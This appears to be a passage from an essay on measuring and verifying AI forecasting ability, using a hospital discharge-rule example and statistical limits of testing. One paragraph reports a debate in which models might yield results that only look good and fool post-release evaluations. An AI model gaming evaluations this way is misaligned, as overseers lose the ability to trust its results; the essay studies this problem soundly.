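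The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of research tasks that AI can complete in practice. He cites figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. These figures have the great advantage of coming from real work, but they could understate progress if employees give the models harder work as the models improve.

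Some learning transfers from mathematics to code, and from tidy tasks to somewhat messier ones. The transfer gets weaker as success gets harder to check, though part of that decline may come from poor measurements, which can hide both good and bad judgement.

### Having foresight and showing it

Suppose transfer succeeds completely, and the model correctly predicts that a new discharge rule will lower deaths from 3.0% to 2.7%. The hospital would still need a trial lasting more than seven years to confirm this, and until then it could not distinguish the correct forecast from another model's confident mistake.

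The hospital could instead test the model on many forecasts that are easier to check, then trust it on the rest. This works if the easy cases resemble the hard ones. Disasters are the hardest to test for. To show that at most one in a thousand of the rules the model classifies as safe has a catastrophic flaw, the hospital would need to follow 3,000 such rules without a disaster, each for long enough that any flaw would have appeared.

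Ngo is more optimistic about checking models after release. He expects society to put far more effort into evaluating powerful AI systems than into scoring any one training example, perhaps with thousands of researchers studying the systems' effects for years. A model never trained on those evaluations would have had little chance to learn how to fool them. Christiano replies that developers will try several training methods and keep whichever does best on these evaluations. A model that produces good results and one that produces results that only look good would both pass, so the evaluations couldn't show which method had worked.

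This can be partly tested now. The hospital could train a model on deaths within seven days of discharge, then use its archive to test the model on deaths within 30 days and a year. How quickly accuracy fell would show how well the model predicts further ahead, though only under the old rule. Having a model forecast the results of randomised trials tests whether it can predict the effects of actions. In Vivalt's comparison, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were better than guessing the average effect, although it may have been trained to forecast.

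To test whether the model can foresee rare disasters, the hospital could plant flaws in copies of the discharge rule and ask the model to find them. If the model found all 100 flaws in a varied set, the rule of three would put the share it misses below about 3%. That limit would apply only to the kinds of flaw the staff had thought to plant.
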